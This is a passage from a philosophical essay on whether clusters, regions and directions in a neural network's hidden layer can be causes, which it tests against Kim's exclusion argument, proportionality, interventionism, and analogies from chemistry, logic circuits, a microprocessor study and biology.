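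Block also objects to Kim's use of the idea that the lower-level cause does all the causal work and leaves none for anything else. This idea treats causal work as a quantity that we can add up across levels, which makes no sense if causation depends on causal laws and there are such laws at several levels. Thomasson, in *A Nonreductivist Solution to Mental Causation*, separates two relations that the argument treats as one. In the network, the pattern *determines* that the layer is in the region, and it *causes* the output to fire. An explanation that cites one of these relations doesn't compete with one that cites the other.

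The exclusion principle therefore seems too strong where one candidate guarantees the other. But rejecting it doesn't make the region a cause without some positive reason to count it as one. The pattern for "cat" also guarantees that the activities sum to more than 0.2, and that clearly isn't why the output fires, since the consonant's activities do too.

### Causes that fit their effects

Yablo gives an example about a pigeon, which the Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) describes. Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and no others. Someone shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. Yablo thinks it is better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red too. He sometimes goes further and says that only the claim about red is true.

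His test uses the idea of *screening off*. Candidate x screens off candidate y from an effect if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. A cause is *proportional* to its effect when it screens off everything more specific than itself and nothing less specific screens it off. In other words, a proportional cause is enough for the effect and includes no more than the effect required. For the pattern (0.9, 0.8) and an output that either fires or doesn't, the candidates fare as follows:

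| Candidate cause | Enough to fire the output? | More than was needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact pattern (0.9, 0.8) | Yes | Yes: (0.5, 1.2) also fires it |
| A pattern within 0.35 of (0.7, 1.0) | Yes | Yes: (0.6, 0.5) is outside and fires it |
| A sum of exactly 1.7 | Yes | Yes: a sum of 1.1 also fires it |
| A sum above 1 | Yes | No |
| A sum above 0.2 | No: the consonant has one | – |

Moving the layer's activations from (0.9, 0.8) to (0.5, 1.2) changes nothing downstream, but moving them to any point on the near side of the line turns the output off. So the proportional cause is the region beyond the line, and the exact pattern is too specific.

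This is not quite the result Shea needs. The candidate in the second row, a small circle around the two vowels, is closest to a cluster in his original sense, and it fails for the same reason as the exact pattern. The only candidate that passes is the region he would get by redrawing clusters according to their effects. Which candidate passes also depends on how we describe the effect. If the output's strength grew with the sum, being beyond the line would not be enough to produce an output of exactly 1.7. The proportional cause of that output would be the layer's position along the direction (1, 1), which the two vowels share.

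Yablo compared the relation between physical and mental properties to that between scarlet and red. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that mental properties don't fit the comparison. For example, it argues that nothing can be a specific version of two different general properties, as scarlet would be if it were a kind of both red and something else. The pattern for "cat" has the same problem, because it is one way for the sum to be above 1 and for unit 1 to be more active than unit 2. But Yablo's argument doesn't depend on colours. He says the same about a pigeon that pecks at things that are both red and round, where being red is one part of a combination. A region can likewise be part of what is true of a pattern.

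A more serious problem is that proportionality seems to favour very general causes. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses a version of the pigeon case in which Sophie would also have pecked if someone had fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her brain with a current. The proportional cause then seems to be "a red target or food or a tickle or a current", which is little better than "a scarlet target". Yablo suggests balancing proportionality against how natural the property is. The region in the small network easily counts as natural, since a single inequality describes it. Deep networks are harder cases because the patterns in an early layer that eventually lead to the answer "vowel" may be scattered over state space with no simple description, and proportionality alone would select all of them together.

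Proportionality also fails to answer one version of the exclusion argument. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that Kim can grant that the exact pattern is not proportional to the output and still insist that it is sufficient for the output. If anything with a sufficient lower-level cause has no other cause, the region remains excluded. Yablo's test can help show which properties are causally relevant, but we still need the earlier reasons for rejecting the exclusion principle.

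### Program explanation

In papers from 1988 and 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave an account that concedes more to Kim. Suppose that water boils in a closed flask and the glass cracks because some molecules hit one spot hard enough to break it. The water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecules would do this, though the temperature itself didn't strike the glass. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the temperature a *program explanation*, because a computer program likewise ensures that certain events happen in the machine without itself producing them. They would call the molecules causally *efficacious* and the temperature only causally *relevant*.

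Being beyond the line clearly has this kind of relevance, because it ensures that the layer has some pattern that fires the output. It also provides most of what Shea wanted, since it explains why both vowels have the same effect. But Egan defines vehicles as having causal powers and producing behaviour, so a property that merely ensures that something else produces the behaviour would not satisfy her. She could reply that exact patterns have the same problem, because a pattern of activity ensures only that the chip contains some arrangement of charge that produces the behaviour, and so units don't have efficacy either if it belongs only to what directly produces the effect.

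### Making a difference

James Woodward's *interventionism* makes a stronger case for counting the region as a cause. On his account, X causes Y if some intervention that sets X from outside would change Y. One of his examples is a monkey's intention to reach for something. The same intention could have come with a slightly different pattern of firing in the monkey's brain, and the monkey would still have reached.

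Christian List and Peter Menzies developed a similar idea in 2009. They count X as a difference-maker for Y if Y happens in the closest situations where X does, and doesn't happen in the closest situations where X doesn't. The output fires when the layer is in the region and stays off when it isn't, so the region makes a difference. The exact pattern doesn't make a difference, because the output also fires for nearby patterns such as (0.89, 0.8). This reverses the exclusion argument, because the region now excludes the exact pattern.

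That result depends on which situations we compare. If the only alternative to "cat" were silence, with both units at 0, the exact pattern would correlate with firing as reliably as the region does. We have a reason to include "hot", but it comes from the network's task and not from the causal process inside the network.

Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that Woodward's theory, as it then stood, supported Kim. To test whether X causes Y, the theory requires us to change X without also changing Y by some other route. But we can't take the layer out of the region without changing its exact pattern, and the exact pattern affects the output. So no proper intervention on the region is possible, and the theory can't count it as a cause.

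Woodward replied that the requirement makes sense only for variables that can vary independently. If we are testing whether a drug lowers blood pressure, we should hold the patients' diet fixed, because diet could vary while the drug stayed the same. But we shouldn't try to hold fixed the presence of the molecules that make up the drug. Intervening on a property that supervenes on others is intervening on those others in a suitable way. Baumgartner thinks this makes the test too easy to pass, because no experiment could then distinguish a region that causes firing from one that merely accompanies patterns that cause it.

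The revised test still distinguishes between properties that supervene on the pattern for "cat". One such property is unit 1's being more active than unit 2. If we remove it by moving to (0.8, 0.9), the output keeps firing, but if we remove it by moving to (0.1, 0.2), the output stops. Taking the layer out of the region, however we do it, turns the output off. Baumgartner is right that nothing in the experiment shows the region to be a cause *in addition to* the pattern. But someone who takes causes to be difference-makers can deny that there is any further fact to find. *Exclusion Excluded* agrees that the best form of interventionism implies that the exclusion principle is false, but argues that this has a drawback, which becomes apparent once we look at how the mental and physical properties are related.

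In later work, Woodward also claims less for higher-level causes, holding that proportionality can *license* a less detailed description of a cause but doesn't require one. He usually prefers the less detailed description for a practical reason, which is that nobody knows the exact physical state of a monkey. That reason doesn't apply to artificial networks, where a researcher can record every activation exactly. Anyone who prefers the region there needs a better reason, such as that only the region is common to both vowels.

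Corry (2013) observes in *Emerging from the Causal Drain* that the most prominent objection to the exclusion argument is that it fails on some notions of causation. If causation is the dependence of one thing on another, a region can still be a cause. Kim wanted a stronger notion, in which a cause produces its effect. It is less clear whether a region can produce anything, but the same is true of an activation pattern, so it is hard to know which states Kim's argument should rule out as causes.

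### Higher levels and higher orders

The same argument applies to an activation pattern, because it is a higher-level property of the chip. The charges that realise the pattern are sufficient for what the chip does next. If that excludes the pattern as a cause, then the behaviour of electrons presumably excludes the charges too. Kim agreed that an argument that ruled out chemical and biological causes would prove too much, and he tried to avoid that result by distinguishing *levels* from *orders*.

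A property is second-order if having it consists in having some other property that meets a condition. Gozzano discusses Kim's example of having a primary colour, which is having some colour that mixes with others in a certain way. A red thing has a primary colour by being red, and being primary gives red no new causal powers. Kim thinks that mental properties are second-order, and that the properties that realise them cause whatever mental properties appear to cause.

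A property's level depends on what kind of thing has it. Properties of cells are at one level, and properties of the animals they make up are at a higher one. Kim accepts that a whole can have powers that none of its parts has. He calls a property *micro-based* if it consists in having certain parts, with certain properties, arranged in a certain way. The pattern (0.9, 0.8) is micro-based, since it is the property of having a first unit at 0.9 and a second at 0.8, both connected to the output. It can fire the output, although neither unit could do so alone. According to Kim, the exclusion argument works only between properties of the same thing. The first unit's activity is a property of that unit and the pattern is a property of the layer, so the unit's activity can't exclude the pattern as a cause.

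This stops the units from excluding the pattern as a cause, but it doesn't stop the pattern from excluding the region, because the pattern and the region are both properties of the layer. As Block notes, Kim himself accepted that exclusion within a level remained a problem.

The distinction helps to clarify what the region is. "Having some pattern that fires the output" is second-order and a poor explanation, since it amounts to saying that the output fired because the layer was in a state that fires it. "Having activities that sum to more than 1" picks out the same patterns in this network without mentioning the output. If someone changed the second weight to −1, the pattern for "cat" would no longer fire the output, but its activities would still sum to more than 1. A realist about vehicles should choose the sum, which is a less specific property of the layer but not a second-order one.

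### Where the causal powers would drain to

Thomas Bontly argued in 2002 that none of this stops the exclusion argument from spreading, and that Kim's position leaves only the properties of fundamental particles with causal powers. Block made a similar case the following year. He grants that Kim has stopped causal powers from draining out of people into their cells. But the same person has mental, neural, chemical and atomic properties, and each kind supervenes on the next. Powers can therefore still drain from one kind to another, even though all these properties are, in Kim's sense, at a single level. The same applies to a layer of a network, which has a pattern of activity, memory cells holding certain charges, and electrons in certain places.

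Gozzano raises another problem for Kim's claim that supervenience holds only between properties of the same thing. When a person is in pain, certain nerve fibres fire, and the firing is a property of the fibres, not of the person. The pain would therefore not supervene on the firing, so it could change while the fibres kept firing exactly as before. Kim could answer that the pain supervenes on the person's *having* fibres that fire. But that is a property of the whole person, which is what Block needs to argue that causal powers would again drain away to lower levels.

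Kim's last defence is that micro-based properties are identical to arrangements of lower-level ones. If being water is the same as being H₂O, no power can drain from one to the other. Block replies that many higher-level properties can be realised by more than one lower-level arrangement. Diamond and glass have different structures, but both are rigid, and rigidity plays the same part in the laws of motion for both. Infinitely many arrangements realise the region beyond the line, one for each pair of activities that sum to more than 1. Many also realise an activity of 0.9, because a memory cell tolerates a range of charges. Identity therefore doesn't stop the drain at either the region or the exact pattern.

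Whether physics has a lowest level is also an open question. If it doesn't, every cause would have a lower-level cause that excludes it, and the argument would seem to imply that nothing causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer who argues on these grounds that his client's liability depends on an unsolved problem in particle physics. We would reject the lawyer's argument, and Block thinks we should reject the exclusion principle too.

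Some philosophers don't accept that spreading is a defect. They think that if our best metaphysics implies that biology has no causal powers, we have to accept that result. Bliss and Fernandez argue that the claim that Kim's argument spreads to every science can be read in three ways, depending on how we picture the levels, and that only some of these readings are plausible. Kim also said that he never doubted that minds cause things and wanted to know how they could. The drainage objection doesn't answer that question, but it does make it difficult to use his argument against regions while keeping units as causes, which is the comparison that matters for choosing a vehicle.

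### The tendency to cluster and the present state

When Shea defends clusters against the argument, he describes clustering as a property of the whole system, including its architecture, its weights and the rule that each unit applies. He compares it with properties such as flammability, which individual molecules don't have. But this conflates the trained network's standing tendency to give similar inputs similar patterns with the hidden layer's present state of being in a cluster. The network has the tendency even when no sound arrives, whereas the layer is in the cluster only while it processes a vowel.

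Kim's point about levels applies to the tendency. The tendency to group vowels together belongs to the whole network, not to any one unit, and it arises from how the units are connected. It helps explain why a new vowel produces a pattern near the old ones. This defence is still incomplete, because many different sets of weights would give a network the same tendency. A defender of exclusion could say that the exact weights cause all of the behaviour, and those weights also belong to the whole network.

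The present state is different, because being in the cluster and having the exact pattern are both properties of one layer at one moment, so moving up a level does not help. To show that being in the cluster is a cause, a realist about vehicles needs a reason to think that a less specific property can be a cause alongside a more specific one. The subset view, proportionality and difference-making offer such reasons. The realist has to rely mainly on these, since the vehicle of "vowel" on a particular occasion is the present state.

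### Shea's reply: laws at many levels

Shea himself sketches a broader approach. He thinks that one property causes another only if a law of nature connects them, and that laws describe real patterns in the world, which occur on every scale. The links between neighbouring levels usually hold only if other things are equal, and the things that must be equal differ from one pair of levels to the next. Levels a few steps apart may therefore have no lawlike connection, even though the higher properties still supervene on the lower ones. Shea concludes that no level is privileged for describing these patterns, and therefore that causation has no privileged level either.

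Shea even doubts that the lowest level is causal. The equations of fundamental physics work equally well with time reversed, which he takes to suggest that they describe how fields are distributed in space and time, but not what causes what. If he is right, causal powers can't drain to the lowest level, because that level has none. But this view of physics is contested, and he calls it speculative.

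The sketch assumes that causation is a matter of laws, which someone who thinks that causes produce their effects would not accept. It also assumes that generalisations about clusters are laws. "Patterns beyond this line fire the output" is true of one small network because someone trained it that way, and it would stop being true if they changed a weight. A generalisation that held for many networks trained on the same task would have a better claim to be a law. Laakso and Cottrell found similar arrangements in their colour networks, which is some evidence that such generalisations exist, though they measured similarity rather than causation.

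Shea's account of when one level is independent of another also poses a problem for the claim that regions have causal powers. He says that when strict laws link two levels, the higher properties reduce to the lower ones. The link between the two activities and the region beyond the line is simple arithmetic, so it has no exceptions. By his standard, then, the region is not independent of the units' activities, and its causal powers can't come from independence. It could still have them by reduction, as a property of the activities taken together. This works well enough for a region defined by a single sum, but less well for a scattered one, because Shea doubts that a mere list of alternative realisers can cause anything.

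## Higher-level properties in chemistry, electronics and biology

Shea ends his discussion of causation by saying that contentful properties are at least in no worse position than the properties that figure in causal explanations across the natural and social sciences, and he thinks the same of clusters. This is probably true, but almost everyone would count some higher-level properties as causes, while others only summarise or accompany the causes. The comparison supports treating clusters as causes only if they resemble the first kind. For each higher-level property, we can ask what realises it, whether its realisers have anything intrinsic in common, whether scientists treat it as a cause, and how much it resembles a cluster or a direction.

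### Flammable mixtures and mirror-image sugars

Shea uses flammability as an example of a higher-level property because no single molecule has it. A methane molecule can react with oxygen but can't catch fire, since a fire needs the heat from some reacting molecules to set off others. At ordinary temperature and pressure, a mixture of methane and air burns if it is about 5 to 15 per cent methane. With less methane, the reactions give off too little heat to keep going, and with more, there is too little oxygen.

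Paper, steel wool and a mixture of methane and air are all flammable, but they have little in common chemically. They all react with oxygen fast enough to keep the reaction going, but that is almost a definition of flammability. So "it burned because it was flammable" explains very little, like Molière's doctor saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A fire investigator would rather know that a leak had raised the methane concentration to 9 per cent. A methane concentration between 5 and 15 per cent is also a property of the whole mixture, and many exact concentrations realise it. But we can describe it without mentioning fire, and it is accepted as a cause.

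In the small network, being in a state that fires the output is like flammability, and having activities that sum to more than 1 is like having a concentration in the right range. Flammability may be a good comparison for the network's standing tendency to cluster, but concentration is a better one for the state that carries "vowel" at a particular moment.

Shea's other example is stereo-isomerism. Two molecules are stereo-isomers if they have the same atoms, joined in the same order, but arranged differently in space. Glucose has two mirror-image forms, called D and L, and the body gets energy only from the D form, because the enzymes that process glucose don't fit the L form. Shea's statement that the "laevo" form of some sugars is not digested needs a small correction. Strictly, "laevo" refers to sugars that turn polarised light to the left, and ordinary fructose does that but is digestible.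 Whether an enzyme fits a sugar depends on how the sugar's atoms are arranged, and the direction in which the sugar turns light is a poor guide to that arrangement.

Apart from small bends and vibrations, all molecules of L-glucose have the same arrangement of atoms, so in this case the realisers share an intrinsic property. Biochemists readily treat the arrangement as a cause, but it makes a difference only to some effects. L-glucose and its mirror image, D-glucose, give off the same heat when they burn, and enzymes respond to them differently only because enzymes also have a handedness.

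The direction of a pattern, meaning how its activities are arranged, matters only to units with certain weights, just as the handedness of a sugar matters only to some of the things that react with it. Suppose we swap the two activities for "cat", which changes the pattern from (0.9, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.9). The sum stays the same, so the original output unit still fires. But a unit that subtracts the second activity from the first, and fires when the result is above 0, fires before the swap and not after it.

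### Acidity

Acids vary more than the molecules of one sugar do. An acid gives up hydrogen ions under one definition and accepts a pair of electrons under another, so boron trifluoride counts as an acid under the second even though it contains no hydrogen. But solutions in water have a simple common measure, the concentration of hydrogen ions, which chemists express as pH.

Hydrochloric acid at 0.001 moles per litre has a pH of 3. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, has to be about 58 times as concentrated to reach the same pH, because only a small fraction of its molecules release their hydrogen ions. The two solutions contain different molecules in different amounts, but both turn blue litmus paper red because they have the same concentration of free hydrogen ions. Neutralising the acetic acid takes about 58 times as much alkali as neutralising an equal volume of the hydrochloric acid, because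 more acetic acid molecules release their hydrogen ions as the alkali uses up the free ones.

The patterns for "cat" and "hot" are related in much the same way, since an output unit that adds the activities responds equally to both and one that subtracts them does not. Litmus responds to the concentration of free hydrogen ions, which is a property of the whole solution and not of any single ion. This is a reply to the objection that the ions are an ingredient of both solutions, whereas no part of the hidden layer holds the sum.

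Kistler argues in *The Material Mind* (2025) that a property can be real even when it is explained by the properties of smaller parts. Chemists can explain acidity from the properties of atoms and molecules, but in his view this does not show that only the atoms and molecules are real causes. A ruby is red, although none of its aluminium, oxygen or chromium atoms is. Early in the twentieth century, some philosophers thought that the properties of compounds could never be predicted from those of their atoms, but quantum physics later showed that many of them could. If Kistler is right, the fact that simple arithmetic links two activities to a region of state space is no reason to deny that the region is real.

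### Logic levels

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) explains why engineers use the voltage ranges to which Shea compares clusters. Suppose a voltage between 0 and 1 represented the brightness of a point in a picture. Each circuit that copied the voltage would add a small error. The new voltage would still represent a valid brightness, so later circuits couldn't detect the error, and errors would accumulate. Engineers avoid this by using only two values and leaving a gap, the "forbidden zone", between their voltage ranges. A circuit may treat a voltage in the gap as either value, and need not do so consistently.

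In TTL, a family of 5-volt circuits, an input of 0.8 volts or less counts as 0, and an input of 2 volts or more counts as 1 (LibreTexts, *Logic Signal Voltage Levels*). Shea's dividing line of 1.4 volts is the midpoint of the gap. Each circuit switches at some voltage in the gap, but the manufacturer doesn't guarantee which. The limits for outputs are stricter. A standard TTL circuit puts out at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1 (Shelton 2015), so noise can shift the voltage by up to 0.4 volts on its way to the next circuit without changing the bit.

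Within TTL, all 1s share an intrinsic property, a voltage of at least 2. This is not true across different kinds of circuit. In CMOS, another family, an input must reach 3.5 volts to count as a 1 on the same 5-volt supply. A voltage of 2.7 counts as a 1 in TTL, but its effect in a CMOS circuit is not guaranteed. Texas Instruments' *Comparison of Switching Standards* covers supplies as low as 0.8 volts, and a full-strength 1 in such a circuit would count as a 0 at a TTL input. Whether a voltage counts as a 1 or a 0 therefore depends partly on the circuit that receives it.

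Engineers treat logic levels as causes. They might say that an alarm failed to sound because its control line stayed low, without caring whether "low" meant 0.1 or 0.3 volts. This is justified because they designed the alarm to respond the same way to every voltage in the range. "A 1 here produces a 0 there" is the sort of higher-level law that Shea's account of causation requires, but it holds because people built the circuits to work that way.

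Inputs of 2.1 and 4.9 volts produce the same bit at the output of a TTL circuit, so the difference between them goes no further. The output unit in the small network also removes differences between patterns in the same cluster, because it either fires or doesn't. But most units in today's networks have graded outputs, so these differences can pass to the next layer and even grow there. Shea calls his comparison "inexact" for this reason. Training also doesn't guarantee any gap between the patterns that make an output unit fire and those that don't.

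### From voltage to direction

When a network runs on a chip, we calculate a unit's activity from lower-level physical states, just as we calculate a position along a direction from activities. Suppose a chip runs the two-unit network and stores each activity in hundredths, as an eight-bit whole number. Each bit is a voltage or charge within some permitted range.

| Sound | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total sent to the output unit |
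|---|---|---|---|
| the *a* in "cat" | 0.9 = 01011010 | 0.8 = 01010000 | 1.7 = 10101010 |
| the *o* in "hot" | 0.5 = 00110010 | 1.2 = 01111000 | 1.7 = 10101010 |

The eight places are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The bits for unit 1 in the first row give 64 + 16 + 8 + 2 = 90, which represents an activity of 0.9. So a unit's activity is a weighted sum of bits, just as a position along a direction is a weighted sum of activities. Real chips often use more complicated number formats, but a rule still extracts each activity from a group of bits. The step from units to directions is therefore no less physical than the step from bits to units.

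The chip also stores the total once it has computed it, and the total is then as physical as any activity. It is the first thing in the chip whose bits are the same for both vowels. Units usually have no fixed location, because a chip running a large network uses the same circuits to compute one unit after another and moves the results around its memory. A neuron is a cell with a definite place in the brain, but its firing rate, which researchers often use as its activity, is an average over a stretch of time.

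Units are still special in one respect, though not because they are more physical. Shea mentions a result by Paul Smolensky about linear networks, in which each unit passes on the total it receives. We can replace the hidden units of such a network with directions without changing its behaviour. For example, we could give the small network one hidden unit that computes the sum of the original two and another that computes their difference, so that the sum direction becomes a unit. "Cat" would then produce (1.7, 0.1) and "hot" would produce (1.7, −0.7). If we also changed the output weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0), the output for every input would stay the same as before.

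This doesn't work if the hidden units turn negative totals into 0, as units in many networks do. Suppose a sound gives the original units totals of −0.5 and 1.2. Their activities are then 0 and 1.2, which together are enough to fire the output. The new unit would add the totals first and get 0.7, which isn't enough. So in nonlinear networks, which include nearly all interesting ones, the units matter because the network applies its rule to each of them separately. This is a fact about the computation and would remain true if the network ran on different hardware.

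### A microprocessor as a test case

Engineers know which higher-level states matter in a digital chip, so researchers can use a chip to test methods for finding such states. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Commodore 64 and (in a nearly identical version) an Atari games console. Their simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. They had the simulated chip start up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, treated these as its behaviours, and analysed it as neuroscientists analyse brains.

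Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time to see whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others were necessary for only one game. Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors were parts of simple circuits, such as adders, which have nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might. The removals showed which transistors the chip needed to start each game, but not what any of them contributed. Jonas and Kording think they might have learned more if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation, such as adding two numbers.

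The other methods had mixed results. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest point on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording display was directly involved in setting that brightness. Most pairs of transistors showed little correlation, but treating all the transistors as independent predicted the behaviour of larger groups very poorly. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brains. These rhythms were real, but Jonas and Kording call their specific frequencies and locations epiphenomena because they were by-products of the computation.

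Jonas and Kording studied a chip using a method that resembles the search for directions in a neural network. They looked for a few signals that, added together in different proportions, would approximately reproduce the activity of all the transistors. They found six and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock causes things in the chip, but this doesn't make the recovered signal a cause, because no circuit in the chip combines the transistors' activity in the proportions that would produce that signal. In a neural network, units in the next layer do take weighted sums, so a direction may correspond to something the network itself computes.

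Engineers explain the 6502 as transistors that form logic gates, gates that form adders, and adders that form part of an arithmetic unit, which works on numbers held in registers. For most purposes this explanation ignores what individual transistors do. So individual transistors, though the easiest parts to remove, were the wrong place to look for what carries content. A number in a register, which is a state of many transistors together, is a better candidate.

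*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the lesson to artificial intelligence, arguing that current interpretability methods also produce maps of correlations in systems whose organisation nobody has specified. It counts activation patching among these methods, even though patching doesn't merely record correlations but changes a network's state by copying in activity from another run. Jonas and Kording also intervened, by removing transistors, but they learned little because they intervened on the wrong thing.

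*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes testing such methods on artificial networks, since methods need testing where the truth is already known. It also points out that neuroscientists rarely say what they would count as understanding. A trained network is a less complete test than the 6502, because researchers can know every weight and activity in it but have no engineers' diagram showing which combinations of them matter.

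### Genes, oxygen carriers and fitness

Biology is a better comparison for trained networks in one way, because nobody designed the higher-level properties of living things. Genes, which Egan compares with vehicles of content, are an example. A cell translates DNA into protein three letters at a time, and 61 of the 64 possible triplets each stand for one of 20 amino acids. Leucine has six triplets, including CTT and TTA, which share only their middle letter. Many different stretches of DNA can therefore produce the same protein.

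The leucine triplets are alike mainly in their effect within a particular kind of cell machinery. The triplet TGA ends a protein in most of a human cell, but in the mitochondria, which have their own machinery, it stands for the amino acid tryptophan. Similarly, the same voltage can count as a 1 in one family of circuits and as a 0 in another. Biologists still treat genes as causes, with good reason, since changing one can cause a disease. The choice of triplet also sometimes affects how fast a cell makes the protein, so differences between realisers can matter, as differences within a cluster can.

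Oxygen carriers have even less in common. Vertebrates have haemoglobin, which binds oxygen with iron held in a ring-shaped structure called haem. Octopuses use haemocyanin, which contains copper, and some marine worms use haemerythrin, which contains iron but no haem. All three bind oxygen where it is plentiful and release it where it is scarce. To be an oxygen carrier is just to play this role, and a different molecule plays it in each of these animals. If different networks turned out to recognise vowels by quite different internal states, "the vowel vehicle" would be a term like "oxygen carrier". It would be useful for comparing networks, but it wouldn't name a single property that was causally active in all of them.

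Fitness is an extreme case. A bacterium that resists an antibiotic and a gazelle that outruns cheetahs may share no relevant physical property and still be equally fit, meaning that we can expect them to leave equally many offspring relative to their rivals. Yet biologists can make precise predictions from fitness. A type that makes up 1 per cent of a population and leaves 10 per cent more offspring than the rest in each generation will make up about 54 per cent after 50 generations, whatever the source of its advantage.

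Philosophers nevertheless dispute whether fitness causes this change or only summarises the effects of sharper teeth, thicker fur and so on. This is a problem for anyone who follows Shea in explaining higher-level causation by higher-level laws, because showing that a generalisation is reliable and holds across very different realisers does not settle whether the property it mentions is a cause.

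### Small balls and green balls

The philosopher Elliott Sober uses a well-known example, a child's toy, to distinguish properties that cause an outcome from properties that merely accompany the cause. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as a stack of four platforms with holes that get narrower from top to bottom. When someone puts in balls of different sizes and colours and shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, since their colour has no effect on whether they fall through. Sober draws the same distinction in evolution, where hearts may exist because they pump blood but not because they make a thumping noise.

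We can separate the effect of size from that of colour by asking what would happen to a small red ball or a large green one. We can test the property "unit 1 is above 0.3" in the small network the same way. The property is true of the patterns for both vowels and false of the pattern for the consonant, so in the three recorded samples it matches firing perfectly, as does a sum above 1. But the pattern (0.1, 1.2) lacks the property and fires the output, since its sum is 1.3, while (0.8, 0.1) has the property and doesn't fire the output, since its sum is 0.9. The activity of unit 1 contributes to the sum, but its being above 0.3 only coincided with what makes the difference, as the colour of the balls did.

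Jerry Fodor retold the example with red round marbles and round holes. As Sober quotes him, Fodor attributes our judgement to the fact that green round marbles would have gone through if there had been any, and considers whether a "very local law" might cover such facts. Shea's account faced a similar question about generalisations true of only one trained network. The toy makes such generalisations seem more acceptable. "Balls below this size reach the bottom" may hold only for one toy, but it is enough to show that size matters there and colour doesn't.

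The toy doesn't refute the exclusion argument, because size and colour can vary independently, whereas a region of state space and the exact patterns inside it cannot. But the width of a ball offers a closer parallel. If the narrowest holes are 10 millimetres wide and a ball is 9.3, its exact width guarantees that it is under 10 millimetres wide, just as the exact pattern for "cat" guarantees a sum above 1. Even so, people usually say that the ball fell because it was narrow enough to fit, and regard its exact width as an irrelevant detail.

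A defender of exclusion could reply that ordinary judgement is wrong about balls too. Lawrence Shapiro and Sober argue that we should test whether a higher-level property is a cause by changing it and looking for effects. Baltimore (2010) defends the exclusion reasoning against them in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach*.

### How far the comparison goes

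Hydrogen ion concentration and logic levels are causes even though more basic states realise them, so a cluster or a direction in a neural network could also be a cause. But the rhythms in the microprocessor could have been causes too, and they turned out to be by-products. A cluster that is real and appears clearly in a diagram may still be a by-product.

Clusters also lack the uniformity of the clearest cases. Molecules of L-glucose have the same structure wherever they occur, so a chemist who has studied one sample knows a great deal about the next. Patterns in the vowel region of one network share a property of that layer, such as a sum above 1, but the vowel patterns in another network may resemble them only in how they are arranged relative to that network's other patterns.

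Circuits are easier to interpret than neural networks because their designers decided in advance which voltages would count as a 1. A TTL circuit that steadily puts out 1.4 volts is faulty by a published standard. Hidden layers have no such standard, so a pattern that falls between two clusters is not a fault.

The choice of samples also affects clusters more than chemical properties. Methane burns between the same limits whichever mixtures a chemist tests. In the small network, the cluster formed by "cat" and "hot" is centred at (0.7, 1.0). Adding a whispered vowel with the pattern (0.6, 0.5) moves the centre to about (0.67, 0.83), but the line where the activities sum to 1 stays where it was. A region defined by its effects on the next layer is therefore more like a chemical property than a cluster defined by the closeness of samples is.

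Training is more like natural selection than design, which gives some reason to expect that the states it produces are causes. Backpropagation, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how the adjustment would affect the network's errors. If all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, backpropagation doesn't change its incoming weights, because the unit has no effect on the output. A state that training has shaped has therefore probably affected the output at some stage. But training can also carry along states that have no effect but accompany ones that do, as the toy does with green balls. And like the eyes of a cave fish, a state that helped early in training may do nothing by the end.

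## Whether overlapping information can act as separate causes

Each candidate vehicle discussed so far has carried a single content. But the same weights in a trained network usually store many pieces of information at once, which makes it hard to see how one piece could cause an output while another played no part. Yet people often explain behaviour by picking out one of a person's many beliefs as the cause. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then nobody has beliefs.

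### Beliefs that act one at a time

Ramsey and colleagues begin with three ordinary assumptions about beliefs and desires, which they together call *propositional modularity*. These states have meaning, they cause behaviour and other beliefs, and they are "functionally discrete", so someone can gain or lose one and keep the rest. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

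Discreteness matters most when someone has two reasons for doing the same thing. Alice wants to send some e-mail from her office and to talk to her research assistant, who she thinks is there. She may go only because she wants to see her assistant, even though the e-mail would have been reason enough on another day. The same can happen with beliefs. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about whether he used one or both.

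Ramsey and colleagues trained a network in which they thought there would be no such fact. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it learned to judge 16 propositions, ten true (such as "Dogs have fur") and six false (such as "Fish have fleas"). Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. All 16 answers depended on the same 68 weights and five *biases*, which are fixed numbers that units add to their totals. A second network, trained the same way but with "Fish have eggs" added, had different weights throughout.

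In some older models of memory, each proposition has its own node, and a researcher can check whether a search passed through it. Ramsey and colleagues found no equivalent of such a node in their networks. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition played a part in a particular answer. They also argued that although the two networks both store the information that dogs have fur, their units and weights share no property that would support a generalisation to other networks. If so, "believes that dogs have fur" would not describe a real psychological kind.

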